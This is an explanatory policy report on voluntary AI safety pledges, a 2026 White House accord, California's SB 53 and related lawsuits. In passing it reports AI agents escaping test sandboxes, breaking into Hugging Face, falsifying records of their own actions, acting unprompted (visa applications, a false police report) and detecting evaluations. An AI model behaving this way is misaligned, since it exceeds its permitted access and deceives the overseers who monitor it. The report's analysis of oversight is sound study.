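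That would affect self-regulation well beyond Anthropic. Companies usually weaken their own rules because of competitors or investors, but here the government penalised a company for keeping one. Other developers with similar limits would have to consider whether to keep them and risk losing a contract and their standing with every firm that supplies the military.

As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

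## Pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two of its limits, but the White House has asked AI companies to accept new ones, notably in 2023 under President Biden and in 2026 under President Trump. Both times the companies signed a short document that no law required them to follow.

### The eight promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises stayed in place.

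The July and September 2023 pledges applied only to future models. The July text covered generative models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company with weaker models could release several new ones before the pledge applied to any of them. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The whole document was three pages long, and some of its eight promises were much easier to check than others.

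| Promise | How easily an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Have staff and independent experts attack new models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | Partly: the text lists the risks to cover but not how much testing is enough |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Partly: membership of a forum is public, but what members tell each other is not |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | Hardly: the steps are specific, but they happen inside the company |
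| Reward outsiders who report faults | Easily: a reward scheme has to be public to work |
| Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them | Easily: anyone can examine the product |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | Easily, though a report may exist and still say little |
| Study risks to society, support safety teams, advance privacy and protect children | Hardly: the wording is too broad |
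| Use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people understand it | Hardly: a great many projects might count |

For none of the eight did the document say what evidence would show that a company had done enough.

### Turning the promises into scores

Wang and colleagues therefore had to write their own tests. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and gave each of the 16 companies a pass or a fail on every indicator, making 480 decisions in total. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 decisions, about 76%. The whole group settled the rest.

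One indicator measured whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. Companies had promised only to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers first checked whether the company named such a team, then looked for evidence that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks.

Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but failed because it gave no clear evidence that the team had any power. Amazon had trained employees to think about fairness and privacy, but it failed because such training does not give anyone authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Between them, they described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams that could use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

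This was a strict but sensible reading of a vague phrase, since ethics staff in the interview studies most often lacked authority. Another researcher might have scored it differently. Microsoft failed even though it has a permanent office that reviews its riskiest projects. The study also states its test inconsistently, requiring both resources and authority in one place and accepting either in another.

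### The results

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, passing 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, were the six highest scorers, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone could earn a company two of the 30 points for sharing information, but that explains at most about 7 percentage points of the gap. The first seven signatories also scored higher (69%) than the eight that joined in September 2023 (45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises matched what the first group was already doing.

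The average score was lowest for protecting model weights, at 17%. The three indicators were whether the company kept its weights in a secure environment, tried to detect threats from its own staff, and limited access to people who needed it for their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three, and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats.

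The 17% average counts Palantir as a zero, although it does not develop frontier models as far as the researchers know. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, and giving it full marks by default, as the study does elsewhere, gives 23%, so the result is poor in any case. Meta's zero is less worrying than it looks, because the promise covered only unreleased weights and anyone could download Meta's leading model at the time.

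Companies did far better on marking AI-made images and sound, averaging 92%, though those whose models produced neither passed automatically. The eight companies whose models produced either averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults. This is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

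Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks, and only they had a regular way to share non-public information with the government. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Anthropic had asked 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution for an AI system, but the researchers judged that this taught people too little about the technology.

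### What a low score means

A fail means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. For example, Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but failed the red-teaming indicator because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

The companies could fairly object that only one of the eight promises obliged them to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators with public evidence, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

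A high score can mislead too, because the researchers accepted companies' statements as evidence and gave credit for good steps even when a company did something else that undermined them. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Meta's safety staff objected to its plans for romantic chatbots the same year, but a study of public documents could not have picked this up.

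A pass also does not show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The 53% is therefore best read as a measure of how much of the agreement the companies could document in public, rather than how much of it they kept.

In 2024 MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-made content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Some companies interpreted the promises loosely. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting. They praised Anthropic for a web page that listed its commitments and what it had done about each.

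The researchers recommend that future pledges state a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They also want pledges to fit each company's business, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. They want companies to report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

### The Seoul commitments

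In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House. The others included Elon Musk's xAI and non-US companies such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. The companies promised to manage risks better, to be accountable for developing and releasing models safely, and to be open enough with outsiders.

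The main commitment in the agreement was that each company would have a safety framework. This is easier to check than a promise to "protect children", because anyone can see whether a framework has been published. But each company writes its own, and a METR review cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) found that the frameworks differed substantially and had no common threshold for a dangerous capability. A company could therefore meet the commitment by publishing a weak framework, or by publishing a strong one and later rewriting it.

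Governments' own commitments also weakened. An international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit was supposed to coordinate model testing. According to Rost, the network deteriorated when the United States withdrew from joint tests. Britain's institute still tests frontier models, but companies can refuse it access, and no one has to tell Parliament or the public when they do.

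### The White House accord of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers broke into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

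*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Zuckerberg had proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, though both had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and in Seoul.

The terms fit on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

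1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
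4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

If a company's monitoring software misses an agent that has reached the internet during a test, the internal team should notice the failure. If the team doesn't, or if managers ignore the team, the auditor may still find the fault and can report it to directors who do not run the company. OpenAI could have benefited from this arrangement in the summer of 2026, when its leaders did not know what the staff handling the first alerts had found.

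The accord is narrower than the 2023 promises, since its four layers leave out privacy, bias and the marking of AI-made content. But it adds an outside auditor to check whether the company's own safeguards work, which the earlier document lacked. Reports go to the board, though none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or lets the auditor stop a release.

When the companies signed, the accord had no deadlines, no penalties and nobody to enforce it. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), its text acknowledges that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

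### Taking responsibility or avoiding rules

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, defended the accord by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's more cautious view that the accord was only "a start". Amodei also told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

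Sacks has a point, because directors who have received an auditor's warning can hardly claim ignorance after a serious incident. But this kind of responsibility works only if someone can hold the company to it, and the accord leaves that largely to the company's own directors. OpenAI's board had far more power than that in 2023 and still could not enforce its dismissal of Sam Altman.

Critics of the accord include the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and two co-authors, who complained that the White House wanted AI companies to police themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, makes the narrower criticism that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. Desai's question is still a good one, because each company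 hires its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on its client, even if it is called "independent".

### From signatures to deadlines

The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, poor fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

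The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are to run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Stan adds that no new laws or rules came up at the first meeting.

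On 3 December the task force met the six companies again and agreed the first deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and an announced timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By the same day each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

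These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any models. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of protection.

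The accord also sets the same requirements for companies in very different positions, a mistake that Wang and colleagues had found in the promises of 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had invited outside evaluators to work with them before the December meeting, so the deadlines may require little new from them. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the most serious risks from its products may arise at the companies that buy them.

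### Pledges compared with statutes

In April 2026, Rost, who heads the Superintelligence Governance Institute, compared voluntary pledges with other ways of overseeing AI, before the accord existed. Rost used six criteria from political theory to rate each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost grouped the promises of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as one voluntary arrangement, and rated it alongside the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices that use AI.

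| Criterion | Question | Voluntary pledges | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected reasonably accept the reasons given for decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must the company answer to an independent body that can penalise it? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
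| Non-domination | Can the people affected effectively challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest level of authority that can do the job well make the decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would oversight survive if one part of it failed? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Accountability is an example of how the ratings work. It requires a body outside the company that receives information about what the company does, can demand an explanation, and can impose consequences. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and collects reports of harm afterwards. People must justify their decisions before its advisory committees and Congress, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its approval. All three parts work, so the FDA gets the top rating. According to the paper, the agency relies more on manufacturers'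 own reports once a device is on sale, so another rater might have chosen "adequate".

Under the voluntary pledges, companies decided what to disclose, did not have to explain themselves to anyone, and faced no set penalty for falling short. The accord could partly fill these gaps, since an external auditor would give directors information that did not come from managers. But the directors are part of the company, and no outside body can yet impose consequences for breaking the accord. Under Rost's definitions, an arrangement fails on accountability if any of the three parts is missing, so the rating would probably stay the same.

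Some of the ratings are debatable. On corrigibility, voluntary pledges rate higher than Britain's AI Security Institute, which is rated "failing" because it cannot compel a company to change or withhold a model. The pledges are rated "strained" because companies can correct their own models and have sometimes delayed releases. Companies therefore get credit for controlling themselves on a criterion that is supposed to be about outside control. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably have rated the pledges "failing" too.

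The ratings are one person's judgement, and the paper presents its conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. It also cannot establish the cause of the poor result. Voluntary pledges may fail because the models they cover are too capable for outsiders to understand, or because the companies designed weak rules for themselves, which is much easier to fix.

Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how they meet their promises, in a form that others can verify. Rost is more pessimistic, arguing that disclosure achieves little while the same company sets the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, because no outsider can act on what it learns. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, which limits what even full access reveals. These are good arguments for giving outsiders more than documents, but documents are still useful. METR could show how close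 Anthropic was to its research threshold only because the company had let it see the private figures.

The paper takes its most practical suggestion from the FDA, which lets a manufacturer whose AI device will keep changing agree in advance on which changes it may make without asking again. Any other change needs a new review. Safety frameworks also set limits in advance, but the company that wrote them can change them. If an agency had approved Anthropic's original policy on the FDA's terms, Anthropic would have needed the agency's permission to replace its promise to pause.

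A law does not guarantee such control. The EU AI Act lets companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both authorities meant to enforce it. The FDA has lost about 15% of its staff while the number of AI devices keeps growing, and it has not yet authorised a device based on generative AI.

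## California's law holding developers to their own safety plans

A company that broke its pledges to the White House risked embarrassment but no fine. California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, state officials can take a developer to court for breaking its own safety framework, though they do not write or approve the framework.

Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that California lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical knowledge, but makes them disclose the evidence so officials can check it. Lawmakers hoped to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules, because writing them too early might lock in policies that do not work.

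### Duties and fines

SB 53 covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" developer also has annual revenue of more than $500 million. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) compares the 10^26 threshold with the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The main duties and deadlines in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) are as follows.

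| Duty | Deadline | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review it every year, and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days | Large developers |
| Publish a report on each new model | By the time of release | All covered developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | All covered developers |
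| Send the same office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Normally every three months | Large developers |
| Give safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers to the company | Monthly updates to the person who reported | Large developers |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company tests for these risks and protects its model weights, but the company decides how strict to be.

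Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is very little for a frontier developer; OpenAI took in that much about every twenty minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

### Breaking a rule and weakening one

Suppose a developer's framework promises three weeks of outside testing for any model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer finishes such a model just as a rival is about to release one.

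If it releases the model after one week of testing, it has broken its framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it also tells the public that it completed the promised tests, that false statement is a separate violation.

But before the release, the developer could instead shorten the promised testing to one week. It would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, though no official would have to find those reasons convincing. It could also have promised only "appropriate" testing from the start, which would make it hard to show that one week was too short.

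SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because vague ones carry less legal risk. It would also allow a company to revise a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises.

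The duty to publish still has some value, because a company that weakens its framework has to do so openly, and anyone can compare the two versions. Outsiders could not examine Meta's confidential chatbot standards until a reporter obtained them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the new law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities.

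The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these were not enough (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

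Nathan Calvin, the chief lawyer at the campaign group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in a strict reading. But OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses whichever reading is correct. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model instead of correcting the framework beforehand. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

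Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and by early December it had announced no action over the release. A ruling would have been useful, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts will find few violations if they accept a developer's reading of its own ambiguous rules.

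### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

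KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and METR found that some agents had falsified records of their actions. But the state evidently did not think the fourth category applied.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended companies to report every cybersecurity incident. This is reasonable, since a large number of minor reports would make the serious ones harder to find. But SB 53 was supposed to give the state evidence about AI risks, and it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of the year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

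A report would not have informed the public either, because it would have gone only to the state. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries that do not name the companies.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said this and had good reason to defend his bill. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. Calvin claims less than Wiener does, saying that with SB 1047 in place, the state could have started work on compulsory audits earlier. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

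OpenAI opposed SB 1047. It and Meta also lobbied against SB 53, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Legislators weakened the bill after such lobbying, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In August 2026, however, OpenAI asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By then OpenAI was paying for stricter monitoring itself, and a stronger law would impose similar costs on its competitors.

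### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other laws to respond to the attack. He opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance, the same kind of claim that New Mexico had won against Meta.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and misleading the public about its monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of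 Oversight* that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

No court has tested these allegations yet, but the case does not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. If Bonta wins on the claim about misleading statements, companies will have to treat even voluntary safety assurances as claims they may need to prove. Bonta is also asking the court to stop the risky testing, and such an order could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

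Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX a few days earlier. Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, so they too relied on the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that news coverage attributed to an Anthropic model.

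### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to keep them quiet. Employees who face retaliation can sue and recover their legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

The law's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who works on an ordinary product and discovers that someone has switched off a monitor might not be protected.

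SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring would have been protected if their jobs and concerns met the law's conditions. But the law doesn't cover reports to journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, so it would offer little help to someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI.

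SB 53 may also help employees indirectly. The signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter complained that whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct. Now that breaking a published framework is illegal in California, the state's general whistleblower law should protect other employees who report a breach to the authorities.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 became a model for two other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

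Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to the company's internal records might notice a broken promise that outsiders could not find in published documents. But an audit that only checks whether a company follows its own framework cannot make a weak framework stronger.

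The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the act by other means. Like California's law, the code calls for a safety framework from developers of the most capable models. It also calls for them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description much better than it fits California's, though it is less clear how the code treats a test of an unreleased model outside Europe.

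### The case against state laws

Some critics think SB 53 could produce paperwork without making anyone safer. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects that large developers have to file their quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and says the summaries are useful only if officials analyse them. It also warns that as training becomes more efficient, the law's computing threshold will miss powerful models that took less computing power while still covering older, less efficient ones. The state's technology department can recommend a new threshold every year, but the legislature has to adopt it.

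Cost is a weaker objection to SB 53 than to the Illinois law. Most large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, and small companies are exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties. The yearly audits required in Illinois will cost more and take more staff time.

Companies also complain that the rules differ from state to state. A developer facing two reporting deadlines can simply meet the shorter one, but if the states define incidents differently, its lawyers have to assess the same event under each definition. The burden would grow if dozens of states passed their own versions. MultiState (2025) expected New York to bring its law closer to California's, partly to answer this complaint. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047, because he thought the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

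Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), and members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws this way. In 2025 they considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws but rejected it in July. Later that year they considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the provision, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, and Congress left it out.

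The 2026 proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override these laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

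California cannot block a model under SB 53, so a safety advocate might reasonably accept the Senate's exchange of state pre-emption for a federal power to block models. But Congress could drop that power during negotiations and keep the pre-emption, leaving the states with less than they have now. Bonta has warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI because of its past gridlock on AI and data protection, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

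In mid-November a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.
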